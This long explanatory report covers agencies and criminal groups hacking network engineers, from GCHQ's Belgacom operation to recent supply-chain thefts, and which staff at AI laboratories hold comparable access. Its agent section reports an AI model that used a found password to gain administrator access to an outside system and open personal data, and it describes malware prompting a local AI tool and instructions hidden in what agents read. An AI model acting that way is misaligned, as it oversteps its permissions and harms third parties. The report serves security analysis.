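This is probably true of most administrators most of the time, but the harm is larger than it sounds. An implant on a laptop can record whatever the owner types, including messages to family or a doctor. The NSA specialist's list of things to take from an administrator's computer included, as a joke, "pictures of cats in funny poses with amusing captions". The joke makes sense only because the agency takes private files along with the useful ones. Preparing to hack someone is intrusive too. GCHQ had charted the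 home internet address and private devices of the engineer it investigated at Mach's Indian branch, whether or not it ever hacked him. Analysts also sometimes pick the wrong person, so some of those harmed would not have had the access that was supposed to justify the hacking.

An engineer who never learns of the hack feels no distress, but also cannot complain, correct a mistake or ask for compensation. People who think privacy matters only when its loss has consequences will see a small harm here, while those who think people have a right not to have strangers read their messages will see a serious one, however discreet the strangers are. More information about how agencies handle private files would narrow this disagreement but not end it.

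### Is the intelligence worth it, and would the alternative be worse?

The defence is strongest when the agency is looking for a particular dangerous person. If somebody planning a bombing uses a phone on a foreign network, and an engineer's password would let the agency follow the phone, most people would accept a good deal of intrusion on the engineer. Belgium's own behaviour lends some support to the claim that intelligence is valuable. It had just discovered that an ally had hacked its phone company, yet its prosecutors would not risk losing American help in tracking possible terrorists. (Of course, this doesn't show that any of that help came from hacked administrators.)

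The Belgacom case is different, because the documents don't name a bomber, and The Intercept thought GCHQ might also have wanted to spy on European institutions. An agency could reasonably value access to a roaming hub for what it may one day provide, but the same could be said of almost any large network. The possibility that some future target will be a customer is not enough to justify hacking a phone company's engineers, because the same argument would justify hacking the engineers of every major phone company.

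A defender might add that the alternative to hacking one engineer is to collect more data from everyone. An agency that cannot get into an operator's network may tap more cables and copy the traffic of thousands of strangers to catch one suspect. With access to the network, it could follow only the suspect's phone. If those were the only options, hacking the engineer could well be less intrusive overall.

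In practice, agencies use hacking and bulk collection together. GCHQ found Belgacom's engineers by searching a huge store of intercepted cookies, so the hack depended on bulk collection. Once inside, GCHQ moved on to links carrying the data of other operators' customers. Hacking the engineers seems to have widened GCHQ's collection rather than replacing part of it.

The comparison also leaves out the option of asking Belgium for help. Belgium was an ally with its own reasons to fear terrorism, and might have helped with a named suspect, though it would hardly have helped Britain spy on the European Commission. The British code now requires an applicant to explain what other methods the agency tried or rejected. Outsiders will rarely see these explanations, so they cannot tell how seriously the agencies take the requirement.

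### What about everyone else on the network?

The objection is that breaking into an operator exposes its customers, who have done nothing either. GCHQ could reply that having access to their traffic is not the same as reading it, and that its analysts look only for their targets. That is a fair point about how much GCHQ reads, but a weaker one about security, because an implant or a doctored router is a weakness in somebody else's network, and the owner cannot guard a weakness it does not know about. A source close to the Belgian inquiry predicted that criminals and terrorists would have this kind of malware within a few years.

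How much this risk matters depends on how often others find and use such openings. The accounts of the Belgacom case do not mention anyone else getting in through GCHQ's implants, so for the company's customers this was a risk rather than a known harm. Belgacom suffered more definite harm, including failing email and the cost of the clean-up. The investigators could not fully decrypt the files that the malware had prepared for sending, so the company never learned exactly what it had lost. A fair assessment of an operation should include all these harms, even though the agency bears none of them.

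The damage to relations between allies is harder to judge. According to The Intercept, this was the first documented case of one European Union member hacking another's critical infrastructure. Elio di Rupo, then Belgium's prime minister, called it a "violation". But in October 2013, a month after the news broke, the Belgian and British foreign ministers attended a two-day conference in London. Governments expect some spying from their friends. Alexander De Croo, the Belgian minister responsible for telecoms, wondered in 2016 whether Belgium's intelligence services had told the British, "Yes please go ahead, why not?" He had no access to the file, so this was speculation. If Belgium did consent, Britain didn't betray an ally, but the engineers would have just as much reason to complain, and perhaps more, since their own government would have agreed to the hack.

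Britain cited its own sovereignty when it refused to help the inquiry, although it had disregarded Belgium's. This shows the difficulty with treating such hacking as normal. A state that thinks it may hack an ally's engineers should be willing to let the ally hack its engineers in return. The NSA specialist seems to have accepted something like this when he told Maass that "every country spies". That position is at least consistent, but if every capable state acts on it, the people who run networks everywhere become routine targets and the networks become less safe for everyone.

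### Using someone who has done nothing

Some people would object to the agency using an innocent engineer as a tool even if the target were dangerous, the engineer's private files stayed unread, the network came to no harm and nobody had a gentler method. The philosopher Immanuel Kant held that we must never treat people merely as means to our ends, and the specialist called administrators "a means to an end".

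Many moral traditions also distinguish between harm used to achieve a goal and harm foreseen as a side effect. The British distinction between intended and collateral intrusion matches this one. The agency would be better off if it could avoid the messages of the suspect's family, but its plan works only if it gets into the engineer's machine. On this view, hacking the engineer needs a stronger justification than picking up the family's messages, even if the amount of private information is the same. Under British law, the intrusion on the engineer counts as intended, but the same tests of necessity and proportionality apply to both.

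The best reply is that states often use innocent people for important purposes. Courts compel witnesses to testify, and police may search the home of someone they do not suspect if the evidence is there. But a witness lives under the law used to compel them, knows about the demand and can challenge it in court, whereas the Belgian engineer cannot vote in Britain and gets no notice of the warrant. The comparison supports hacking an innocent person in an emergency better than it supports doing so routinely.

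Administrators do not become fair targets just because they took a job that everyone knows gives them valuable access. A defender could also argue that they accepted the risk, but a bank clerk who knows that robbers want the keys to the safe has not agreed to a robbery. The argument is stronger for someone who runs a hostile army's network, because that person is helping with the activity the agency wants to stop, whereas Belgacom's engineers were keeping phones working.

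Evidence cannot settle this part of the dispute. People who judge actions only by their results can approve of hacking an engineer whenever the benefits are large enough and the agency has counted the harms honestly. People who think innocent individuals have a right not to be used will want something closer to an emergency, and some will refuse even then. But both groups have reason to insist that the agency first identify a serious target, and that someone outside the operation then consider the engineer's own interests.

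The NSA specialist's usual practice met the first condition, and GCHQ's operation at Belgacom apparently did not. With the master list the specialist proposed, the NSA would also have waited for a target before hacking an administrator, but there would have been no obvious point at which anyone would ask whether hacking that administrator was justified.

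## Does the route still work, and who uses it now?

Hacking an engineer to get into an employer's network still works, but web encryption now blocks QUANTUM INSERT, the NSA specialist's favourite tool for it, on nearly every site that people visit. In the best-documented recent cases, attackers instead got onto the computers of engineers and developers by sending friendly messages, hiding malware in software or exploiting a home media program. None of these methods requires a tapped cable. Investigators have linked most of these attacks to North Korea, and the usual aim was money.

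### What web encryption closed

HTTPS, the encrypted version of the protocol that carries web pages, defeats QUANTUM INSERT in two ways. It hides the cookie that identified the target. The browser and the site also agree on secret keys at the start of each connection, and the browser rejects any reply made without them, even if it arrives before the real one.

*HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 30 to 45 percent of page loads in Google's Chrome browser used HTTPS in 2015. By around 2020 the share had reached 95 to 99 percent, and it has barely changed since. For public websites alone, it was nearly 97 percent on Linux, 98 percent on Windows and over 99 percent on Android and Mac. TechnologyChecker's *HTTPS Usage Statistics Q3 2026* (2026), a secondary compilation, gives newer figures from Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites. HTTPS accounted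 for 95.1 percent of all requests and just under 99 percent of those made by people, and automated programs explain most of the difference.

The remaining unencrypted page loads still matter, because an attacker needs only one. If 98 percent of loads are encrypted, someone who opens 100 public pages a day would make about two unencrypted loads. Thompson and colleagues noted that users don't see many of these, because the unencrypted address immediately forwards the browser to an encrypted one, and that attackers have used such loads to target specific people.

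But an unencrypted request to a neglected website would not normally carry the LinkedIn or Facebook cookie that GCHQ used to identify its targets. The attacker would have to recognise the target another way, such as by internet address, and in a shared office could again attack the receptionist's computer instead.

Google planned to reduce this opportunity further in October 2026 by making Chrome ask permission before first visiting a public site without HTTPS. Chrome would not keep asking about insecure sites the user visits regularly, and the new default would not cover private addresses, such as an office router's settings page. Administrators probably use such pages more than most people do, but an attacker can tamper with them only from inside the local network, so they don't help an attacker get in.

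QUANTUM was hard to use even before encryption spread. According to the NSA's *Case Studies of Integrated Cyber Operation Techniques*, an undated set of slides, the forgery typically arrived in time only if the traffic went through at least one satellite. The slides also mention QUANTUMBISCUIT, a variant for targets behind large proxies. It had limited success at the NSA, but GCHQ reportedly used it for 80 percent of its hacking access. If that figure is right, GCHQ lost much of this access as encryption spread. What GCHQ uses instead isn't publicly known.

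### Where administrators log in now

Telnet has become rarer, so a tap will catch fewer readable router configuration files. Administrators now do much of their work through cloud consoles, which are websites and command-line tools for controlling machines rented from companies such as Amazon and Google. Many employers also use an identity provider, a service that checks a person's login once and then admits them to many systems.

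After someone logs in, their browser or tool stores a session token, a piece of data showing that they have passed the login checks. Anyone who copies the token can act as that person until it expires, often without a password or a second login check. Session tokens therefore give attackers a new kind of credential to steal in step 4.

The move to the cloud has also made steps 4 and 5 easier by removing the router's access list as an obstacle. A cloud console is on the public internet, so unless the customer restricts access, a thief can use stolen credentials from almost anywhere.

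### What a stranger can still find out

Connection metadata is still visible, so an agency that taps internet traffic can still look for SSH logins by their size and may find the office they come from. Cookies and usernames are now encrypted, so the agency will have more trouble connecting a login to a personal account and is less likely to identify the person.

Attackers who can't intercept internet traffic can often start by identifying a target from LinkedIn profiles, a method GCHQ also used. Open-source developers are even easier to find, because a project's public page generally shows who maintains it.

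Advertising is another source. Trend Micro's *APT Activity Roundup 2026* (2026) describes hackers who posed as advertising buyers, collected location and device data from the online auctions in which apps sell advertising space, and used it to track individuals. Such data lets an attacker recognise one person's device repeatedly, which is part of what GCHQ got from intercepted cookies. The report describes tracking people in general, so it is evidence that the data is available, but not that anyone has used it to find administrators.

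### The LastPass engineer's home computer

LastPass sells a password manager, which stores customers' passwords in encrypted vaults. Hackers stole a backup of its customer database in 2022. The most detailed account is *Penalty Notice LastPass UK Limited* (2025), in which the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, fined the company about £1.2 million.

In the first of two intrusions, an attacker got into a software developer's company laptop and copied 14 of about 200 source code repositories. Investigators never established how the attacker got in. The repositories contained an encrypted key to the backup database, but to use it the attacker also needed a decryption key and an Amazon access key. Only four senior employees had the decryption key, which they kept in their own LastPass work vaults.

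On 12 August 2022, a day after the first intrusion set off an alarm, an attacker broke into the home computer of one of the four, a development operations engineer in the United States. The engineer ran a version of Plex, a media streaming program, that had a known and serious flaw. The attacker used it to install a keylogger and captured the master password to the engineer's LastPass account. Like many colleagues, the engineer had linked a personal vault to the work vault, so the same password opened both. The attacker then got past the second login check with a stolen cookie that marked a device as trusted.

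LastPass replaced its Amazon keys between 16 and 18 August as a precaution, but this did not help because the attacker exported the contents of the engineer's work vault on 20 August. By 22 September the attacker had downloaded the backup, which held data on 1,631,410 customers in Britain alone. The stolen data included names, email addresses, phone numbers and copies of the customers' vaults. The passwords in those vaults were encrypted, and the ICO saw no evidence that the attacker had read them.

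This is very close to the 2012 method without the interception. The attacker put a keylogger on the personal device of one of the four people with the right access, then used the stolen credentials to reach the protected system. It seems unlikely that an attacker hit one of those four by chance the day after the first alarm. The documents taken in the first intrusion could have helped to identify them. But the ICO had no proof that the same attacker carried out both intrusions, so the link between them is a likely inference.

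Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026) describes an intruder who got into a company in late 2025 using Amazon keys that had probably first leaked in a 2022 breach at a password manager. Google does not name the provider, though LastPass fits the description.

### The 3CX employee who was probably not a target

3CX makes telephone software for businesses. The company's *Mandiant identifies the source of internal network compromise* traces the breach of its network to 2022, when an employee installed a trading program called X_TRADER on a personal computer. The program's maker, Trading Technologies, had reportedly retired it in 2020 but left it on its website. Hackers had added malware to the installer, which still carried a valid digital signature from Trading Technologies.

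The malware gave the hackers full control of the computer, and they apparently took the employee's 3CX login from it. Two days later they used this login to enter the company's network through its VPN. They collected more credentials as they moved through the network, and eventually reached the machines that built 3CX's Windows and Mac apps. The apps that customers downloaded then contained malware too. Mandiant, the Google-owned security company that investigated, attributed the attack to a North Korean group.

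3CX had more than 600,000 customers and 12 million users, according to Krebs on Security (2023). MITRE's *3CX Supply Chain Attack* states that the attack affected only some of their systems, and that the hackers then focused on defence and cryptocurrency companies. When the findings came out in April 2023, Mandiant had not yet seen the hackers make money directly from the attack.

None of these accounts shows that the hackers set out to find this employee, or 3CX. They put malware in a program and waited for someone to install it. Zetter Zero Day's *Software Maker 3CX Was Compromised in First-of-its-Kind Threaded Supply-Chain Hack* reported that it was unclear whether anyone else had downloaded the tainted version, and that Trading Technologies said it had no relationship with 3CX. If so, the hackers compromised the machine first and learned afterwards that its owner had a useful job.

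That reverses the order of the five steps. It also removes the problem of choosing the wrong person, because hackers who distribute a poisoned program expect most of their victims to be of no use to them. The case is weaker evidence about administrators, because these accounts don't show that the employee was one. The hackers got inside with an ordinary staff login and found more powerful credentials there.

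### The developer's laptop behind the Bybit theft

In February 2025 hackers stole about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange. Bybit kept some of its funds in a wallet that released money only after several authorised people had approved the transfer, and it managed the approvals through a website run by another company, Safe{Wallet}. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributed the theft to a North Korean operation it calls TraderTraitor.

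The hackers got in through a Safe{Wallet} developer who was "one of the very few personnel that had higher access", according to the company's statement in The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025). On 4 February the developer downloaded what looked like a stock investment simulator onto a Mac, probably after someone persuaded them to. The download infected the Mac, and the hackers took the developer's session tokens for Amazon's cloud.

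Safe{Wallet} required a fresh multi-factor login every 12 hours, which limited when the hackers could work but did not keep them out. heise online's *Billion-dollar coup* explains that they tried and failed to set up access of their own, so they used the developer's live sessions and had to keep to the developer's working hours.

On 17 February the hackers inserted malicious code into the Safe{Wallet} site. NCC Group, a security company, found that the altered page behaved normally except when Bybit was about to make a transaction. On 21 February Bybit's staff approved what appeared to be a routine internal transfer, which gave the hackers control of the wallet. The operation took 17 days from the first download.

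Bybit's signers had followed the security procedure. The weak point was an engineer at another company, whose work many customers relied on, much as mobile operators relied on the engineers at Belgacom. This developer is also the clearest example of a person whose access made them worth great effort to reach.

Google Cloud describes a similar theft by the same group from an unnamed cryptocurrency company. The hackers persuaded a developer to download a fake open-source project, which the developer then moved from a personal device to a work computer using AirDrop, Apple's wireless file sharing. The project installed a backdoor disguised as a tool for managing Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many machines.

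From there the hackers used the developer's existing sessions to enter the company's cloud. They stole the token of an automated account used for releasing software, which had much wider permissions than the developer, and later found an exposed database password. They used it to reset the passwords and two-factor authentication of several valuable customer accounts, then withdrew several million dollars. In a modern company, an automated account may have more access than any employee, and an engineer's laptop is one way to reach it.

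### Fake founders, recruiters and podcast hosts

Axios is a free package that JavaScript programs use to send web requests. Developers download it nearly 100 million times a week from npm, a public library of such packages, according to The Hacker News (2026). On 31 March 2026, somebody used the login of Axios's lead maintainer, Jason Saayman, to publish two malicious versions of the package.

*Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026) reproduces Saayman's explanation. About two weeks earlier, someone posing as the founder of a real company had contacted him and invited him to a Slack workspace. The workspace had the company's branding, channels with LinkedIn posts, and what he took to be fake profiles of the company's staff and other open-source maintainers. The attackers then arranged a Microsoft Teams meeting that seemed to have several participants. He saw a message that something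 on his computer was out of date and installed the missing item, assuming it had to do with Teams. It gave the attackers remote control of his machine.

The first malicious version appeared at 00:21 UTC. Outsiders noticed within about 40 minutes and reported it publicly, but the attackers used Saayman's account to delete the reports. A collaborator contacted npm directly, and npm removed both versions at 03:15. The package is normally downloaded nearly 100 million times a week, or about 1.7 million times in three hours, although many of those downloads would have been of older, clean versions.

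NVISO's *The Axios npm supply chain incident* reported infections among its clients, mainly on developers' workstations and in Docker containers (packaged environments for running software). The malicious versions installed a program that could control Mac, Windows and Linux machines. One compromised maintainer exposed a large number of other people who write and run software, many of whom probably had valuable credentials of their own. The published accounts include no figure for the total loss.

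The campaign continued after the discovery. Help Net Security's *Social engineering attacks on open source developers are escalating* relayed findings from the security company Socket that the attackers were writing to other maintainers on LinkedIn and Slack. They posed as company owners, recruiters or podcast hosts, and again offered a fake update for video-call software. One maintainer nearly fell for a Slack message on 2 April. The attackers also targeted Socket's chief executive and several of its engineers. According to SecurityWeek, the people approached maintained hundreds of packages with billions of total downloads, and the North Korean group UNC1069 was responsible.

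The NSA specialist wanted personal accounts for their cookies, but these hackers now want them as somewhere to send a message. Russian services also appear interested in such accounts, since the FBI published a notice in March 2026 about them targeting accounts on commercial messaging apps.

### Recruiting someone is different from hacking them

An approach on LinkedIn can lead to an engineer being recruited as a source or being hacked. An engineer who is recruited cooperates for money or out of sympathy or fear. They may not know who their real employer is, but they know they are handing something over. In a hack, the engineer only opens a file or installs an update, and the attacker does the rest without their knowledge. The fake recruiters who wrote to the npm maintainers were hackers, because the job was only a pretext for getting software onto a computer.

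Google Cloud's report also describes actual recruitment, in which criminals paid contractors for access to the contractors' clients. Some of those contractors saved a log of their own browser's traffic, which contained live session cookies, and handed it over. This gave the criminals the same kind of credential the Bybit thieves got, without the need for malware.

North Korea has also gotten its own people hired, rather than recruiting existing employees. Its workers use stolen identities to get remote computing jobs, mostly to earn salaries for the state. If an employer gives such a worker administrator access, an attacker can skip the first four steps. Insiders of all these kinds were responsible for 7 percent of the cloud intrusions in Google's sample, none of them on Google's own cloud.

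The difference matters for blame as well as security. A contractor who sells session cookies has betrayed a client, whereas Saayman was the victim of a deception that took two weeks to prepare.

### How common is it?

Google Cloud's report contains two sets of figures for the second half of 2025 that seem to conflict. In cloud and online-software intrusions that Mandiant handled, attackers got in by abusing somebody's identity 83 percent of the time and through a software flaw 2 percent of the time. In a separate sample of intrusions on Google's cloud, flaws in customers' software were the leading cause, at 44.5 percent, compared with 27.2 percent for weak or missing passwords.

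The two samples probably contain different kinds of attack. The Google sample includes many automated break-ins by people who want free computing power to mine cryptocurrency and will use any exposed system they find. Companies tend to call in Mandiant after something more serious, often data theft. An attacker who has chosen a company in advance has more reason to target its staff.

Even so, the 83 percent does not measure attacks on administrators. It covers telephone deception (17 percent), email deception (12 percent), stolen credentials (21 percent) and access through other companies (21 percent), with insiders and smaller categories making up the rest. In some of the telephone cases, the attackers impersonated an employee and persuaded the IT help desk to reset that employee's login. The attackers used the help desk worker's small share of an administrator's powers without hacking the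 worker.

Thefts of money are also easier to count than espionage, because someone notices that the money has gone, so the prominence of North Korea here partly reflects how visible its thefts are. Spies who choose their targets carefully will be under-represented in any list of known cases. The same report mentions Iran-linked hackers who used stolen VPN credentials, kept their access for over two years and took almost a terabyte of a company's data. In another case, hackers linked to a Chinese state-sponsored group copied source code and went undetected for at least 18 months. They had put their malware on the servers from which the company managed its virtual machines, which shows that attackers can sometimes target infrastructure directly, as the NSA did when it hacked routers.

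### What AI changes

AI could reduce the work of finding the right person, deceiving them, and searching their computer. In these cases, its use in searching computers is the best documented.

In August 2025 hackers added malware called QUIETVAULT to Nx, a popular set of programming tools. Google Cloud traced the attack at one company, where a developer's code editor updated an Nx plug-in and ran the malware. The malware stole the developer's access token for GitHub, where the company kept its code. It also sent a prompt to an AI tool already on the computer, telling it to act as "a file-search agent" and list configuration files. The NSA specialist had wanted similar information from an administrator's hard drive.

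The malware posted the stolen token on a public web page. A group that Google calls UNC6426 used the token to enter the company's GitHub account, and had full control of the company's Amazon cloud within 72 hours of the infection. The group copied files, shut down working servers and made the company's private code public.

AI's contribution was modest. Google says in one place that it helped identify useful files, but elsewhere says only that the hackers tried to use it for this. A short conventional program could have found the same files. The hackers got from the token to the cloud with an existing tool and an automated account that had far too many permissions. Their use of AI is still notable because the victim had already installed the AI tool, so they did not have to supply or pay for one.

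The evidence that AI helped with the deception is more ambiguous. Saayman wrote that the attackers had "cloned" the founder's likeness, and he compared their approach to one that Google described in an article on UNC1069's use of AI in social engineering. This makes AI's involvement plausible, but he does not say that the attackers used it, and they could have achieved the same effect with copied photographs and a few accomplices in the meeting.

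AI may also affect the supply of software flaws, which the agencies used to ration carefully. According to a third-party summary of a 2026 report by Google Threat Intelligence Group, Google had for the first time found attackers using AI to create an attack on a previously unknown flaw. If the summary is accurate, such attacks, once scarce, could become available to more groups. The summary does not connect the attack Google found with administrators.

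Google Cloud's *Cybersecurity Forecast 2026* makes the use of AI by attackers and defenders one of its three main themes, but it is a forecast, not a record of attacks. There is good reason to expect AI to reduce the labor these attacks require. GCHQ's team for Belgacom included a specialist in public sources and a data miner, and the attack on Saayman involved two weeks of preparation for a single target. An AI system can read thousands of profiles, write convincingly in the target's language and keep up many conversations at once. It could also check each name on a list of probable administrators.

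Approaching more people also gives more people a chance to report the attacker, though. Maintainers who received similar messages in the spring of 2026 could compare them, and Socket published the pattern within days. AI lets an attacker vary the story for each target, which would make the pattern harder to see, but any target could still report the message. Groups that want money quickly may accept that risk more readily than a spy agency that wants to remain inside a network for years.

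### Which steps still need a tapped cable?

Only QUANTUM INSERT and the bulk searches for cookies and router logins require intercepting internet traffic on a large scale, which few states can do. Each of the five steps now has at least one alternative that does not require it.

| Step | How the agencies did it | How others have done it since |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the administrator | Intercepted router files and logins; public sources | Public profiles and project pages; possibly documents from an earlier break-in |
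| Find a personal account or device | Cookies in intercepted traffic | LinkedIn or Slack accounts; a home computer |
| Compromise a machine | QUANTUM INSERT | A fake update, a doctored program or a known flaw |
| Take credentials and network maps | An implant | Ordinary malware, including keyloggers; theft of session tokens |
| Enter the infrastructure | Stolen credentials, used from a machine the network accepts | Stolen credentials or sessions, used through a VPN or cloud console |

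Interception still lets an agency look for administrators who have no public profile, and traffic records may show whether a machine is in the right office. In 2011, interception also worked without the target making a mistake. A Belgacom engineer only had to open LinkedIn at work, in a browser with a flaw GCHQ could use.

In most of the later cases, the attacker needed the engineer to install something or to leave old software running. A cautious engineer therefore has a better chance against these attackers than against GCHQ in 2011, but many more groups can now attempt such attacks.

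## Who at an AI laboratory holds this kind of access, and has anyone gone after them?

Some engineers at AI laboratories have much the same kind of access as the Belgacom engineers whom GCHQ hacked. Hackers have tried to reach laboratory staff through work and personal email. The attempts described below seem to have failed, but a successful theft is less likely to become public.

### What would an intruder want?

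The most obvious target is a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, because anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a stolen model takes only computing power and a description of its architecture (how its parts fit together), which the weights may reveal. The developer cannot restrict or monitor how anyone uses the stolen copy.

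Research is worth stealing too. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report, covers the methods and design know-how that make models better or cheaper. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power a language model needed to reach a given level of performance. Stolen weights lose value as newer models appear, but a rival can apply a stolen method to its own next model. It can use stolen training code and research plans in the same way, and the plans can also save it from repeating failed experiments.

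Laboratories also hold what customers type into their models, which might include a company's source code or an official's draft speech. In the prospectus it published in the autumn of 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warned that hackers could get users' personal data as well as information about its models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. An agency following a particular person could use such records much as it would use roaming data from a phone company.

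### Who can reach it?

Laboratories publish little about who holds which permissions, and RAND accepted that they cannot responsibly share much of this information. The description below is therefore mostly inferred from how such companies work.

Training a large model can take months, so the system regularly saves the unfinished weights in case of a fault. The engineers who run the training cluster must be able to find, move and reload those files. The engineers who run model serving (the machines that answer customers' requests) handle the finished weights and may also be able to see the requests. These two groups are the closest equivalent to the people who ran Belgacom's core routers.

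Administrators of identity and cloud accounts control which accounts can read the weights, even if they never open the files themselves. An intruder using an administrator's session could give an ordinary-looking account permission to read the weights, then use that account to steal them. The people in charge of the build system, which turns engineers' code into the programs that the laboratory runs, have similar indirect power. At 3CX, hackers who reached the build machines put malware into the apps that customers downloaded. At a laboratory, altered code could run on machines that already have permission to read the weights.

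On-call staff fix faults at night and at weekends, so they may need wide access at short notice. A laboratory can give them that access all the time or only during an emergency. Either way, they may be working from home, and an attacker captured the LastPass engineer's master password on a home computer.

Many of the people who maintain an AI laboratory's computers work for other companies. Anthropic relies on Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Broadcom for computing infrastructure, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reported that Anthropic had agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI, which makes the rival Grok models. So some of the people who maintain the computers that run Claude work for Anthropic's competitors. Whether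 any of them could copy a model depends on how Anthropic encrypts it and who holds the keys.

Research secrets are spread more widely. RAND noted that many more people need to know a model's architecture than need its weights, including researchers who improve the model and engineers who make it run efficiently. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that developers keep research code on their own hard drives and share findings through many kinds of messages. Administrators matter less as targets for these secrets, because an intruder could learn a good deal from almost any researcher. The exception is whoever administers the company's chat and document systems, who may be able to read most of the secrets in one place.

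| Who | What an intruder could reach through them | Nearest equivalent in the telecom cases |
|---|---|---|
| Training cluster engineers | Unfinished weights and training code | Engineers who run core routers |
| Model-serving engineers | Finished weights, possibly customers' requests | Engineers who run core routers |
| Identity and cloud administrators | Anything they can give an account permission to open | Operations centre staff whose logins the routers accept |
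| Build system owners | Machines that run the laboratory's own software | Makers of router software |
| On-call staff | Whatever they may open in an emergency | The night shift at an operations centre |
| Cloud, data centre and contract staff | The hardware, and perhaps what is stored on it | Employees of suppliers such as Gemalto |
| Researchers | Methods, results and plans | No close equivalent |

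Far fewer people may be able to copy a model than work with it. RAND noted that staff can do most work with the weights through a restricted interface, without permission to read the whole file. In 2025 Anthropic announced several clearance levels for employees and separate permissions for each role, according to NBC Los Angeles' *Anthropic will begin sweeping offices for hidden devices*. The announcement suggests that Anthropic had divided access less finely before, but does not show how many people could copy its weights.

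### How does this compare with a telecom engineer's access?

GCHQ wanted access to Belgacom's routers partly to intercept traffic from future targets, so it had to stay inside the network for a long time. Someone stealing a model's weights may need only one successful copy. Belgacom took two years or more to notice the malware, and a thief after a single file would have left long before then.

RAND put the size of leading models' weights in the terabytes and argued that this makes unauthorised copying easier to notice or prevent. A two-terabyte model would take about 44 hours to send out at 100 megabits per second, and more than 18 days at 10 megabits per second. The 85,000 SIM keys that GCHQ collected in two weeks would take up only about 1.4 megabytes, at 16 bytes each.

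But a large transfer stands out only if such transfers are unusual and somebody is watching. Laboratories have good reason to move weights between data centres, so an intruder might be able to disguise a theft as a routine copy, at least until the data leaves the company's machines. In the Iran-linked case that Google Cloud described, almost a terabyte of data left one company. A thief could also send out a model in small pieces, but would then need lasting access, as GCHQ did.

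Lasting access to a laboratory is also more valuable than a single theft. A state that steals one model will fall behind again when the laboratory trains the next, and one that wants customers' requests has to keep collecting them. Size does not protect research methods. RAND observed that a model's architecture is small enough to leave "in the mind of an engineer".

### What changes when software agents do the work?

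Software agents are AI systems that carry out tasks with limited supervision, such as writing code, starting programs and checking the results. Anthropic says in its prospectus that Claude writes code, runs experiments, produces training data and helps to test later models, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic advirtió el peligro de su IA*. An agent that does such work needs credentials for the systems it uses.

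Anthropic's own figures suggest that this work has grown quickly. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, said that Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic merged in May. In September, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development work, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Neither figure measures how many agents hold credentials that could give access to the weights. An agent can write a great deal of code without being able to log in to a production machine.

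There is some evidence that an AI agent may use a credential it comes across. A mistake by an outside company left four Anthropic models connected to the internet during security tests. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reported that one of them, an early version working on an impossible task, found a stored password and used it to get administrator access to another organisation's system. It then obtained more credentials, changed settings and opened somebody's personal data. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were deliberately trying to escape human oversight. No spy was directing this model, but it used the password to gain access, which is why the NSA specialist had wanted saved passwords.

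An attacker who wants an AI agent's credentials doesn't need to identify an employee or find that person's Facebook account or home computer. The attacker might steal the credentials from the machine where the agent runs, much as hackers took an automated account's token in one of Google Cloud's cases. The attacker could also hide instructions in something the agent will read, such as a bug report or a software package's documentation, and hope that the agent follows them.

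The engineer who supervises the agents may become a better target, though. If one person's session can direct many agents, each with its own permissions, an intruder who takes over that session gains more than the engineer's personal access. The laboratory may also find the intruder harder to notice, because many fast, automated actions would look normal. This is a prediction, since none of the known attempts on laboratory staff described below targeted an agent's credentials.

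### Who has tried to reach laboratory staff?

In May 2024 a group that researchers call SweetSpecter emailed some OpenAI employees at their work and personal addresses, posing as a ChatGPT user who needed help. OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024) reports that the attached file, "some problems.zip", contained a shortcut. Opening it would have displayed a document listing what looked like ChatGPT error messages while installing SugarGh0st, a program that lets an attacker control a computer, take screenshots and copy files.

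*Security Brief*, from the email security company Proofpoint, had described a campaign that month against fewer than ten recipients, all apparently connected with one leading American AI organisation, which it did not name. This is almost certainly the campaign OpenAI reported, because the month, the malware and the attachment's name match, and OpenAI's account credits Proofpoint for its picture of the email. Axios (the news site, not the software package) noted in *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack* (2024) that such a small and precise campaign is rare.

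The sender wanted to reach "technical personnel", and Proofpoint thought the likely aim was to get non-public information about generative AI. Proofpoint does not give the recipients' jobs, so it is unclear whether any were administrators. Almost all the addresses used in the group's campaigns appeared to be public, so the group didn't need intercepted traffic to find them.

OpenAI learned of the emails from an outside source and then contacted the employees. It found that its existing security controls had stopped the messages before they reached work inboxes. Such controls would not normally protect an employee's personal email. OpenAI said the attempts to compromise employees' accounts had failed, but it didn't explain how it had determined this for personal accounts.

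The evidence that China was responsible is reasonable but limited. OpenAI called the group a suspected China-based adversary, based on an assessment from a source it considered credible. Proofpoint saw traces of Chinese in the group's earlier campaigns, and Chinese-speaking hackers have typically used this family of malware, but Proofpoint had no other evidence to support the attribution. OpenAI also banned ChatGPT accounts that it linked to the group. A user of one of them asked for variations on a job recruitment message, which suggests that SweetSpecter was interested in posing as a recruiter, like the hackers who wrote to open-source maintainers.

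In 2026 another group used a laboratory's name but, as far as is publicly known, did not attack its staff. ITPro's *Chinese hackers impersonate leading AI figures to harvest credentials* reports Proofpoint's findings on TA419, which Proofpoint considers a China-aligned espionage group. The group posed as a senior Anthropic employee and asked an analyst at an American think tank for comments on the military use of Claude. RBC-Ukraine's *Шпигуни під маскою Anthropic* dates the request to February 2026. In July the group posed as a former White House official and invited people to join an AI policy committee.

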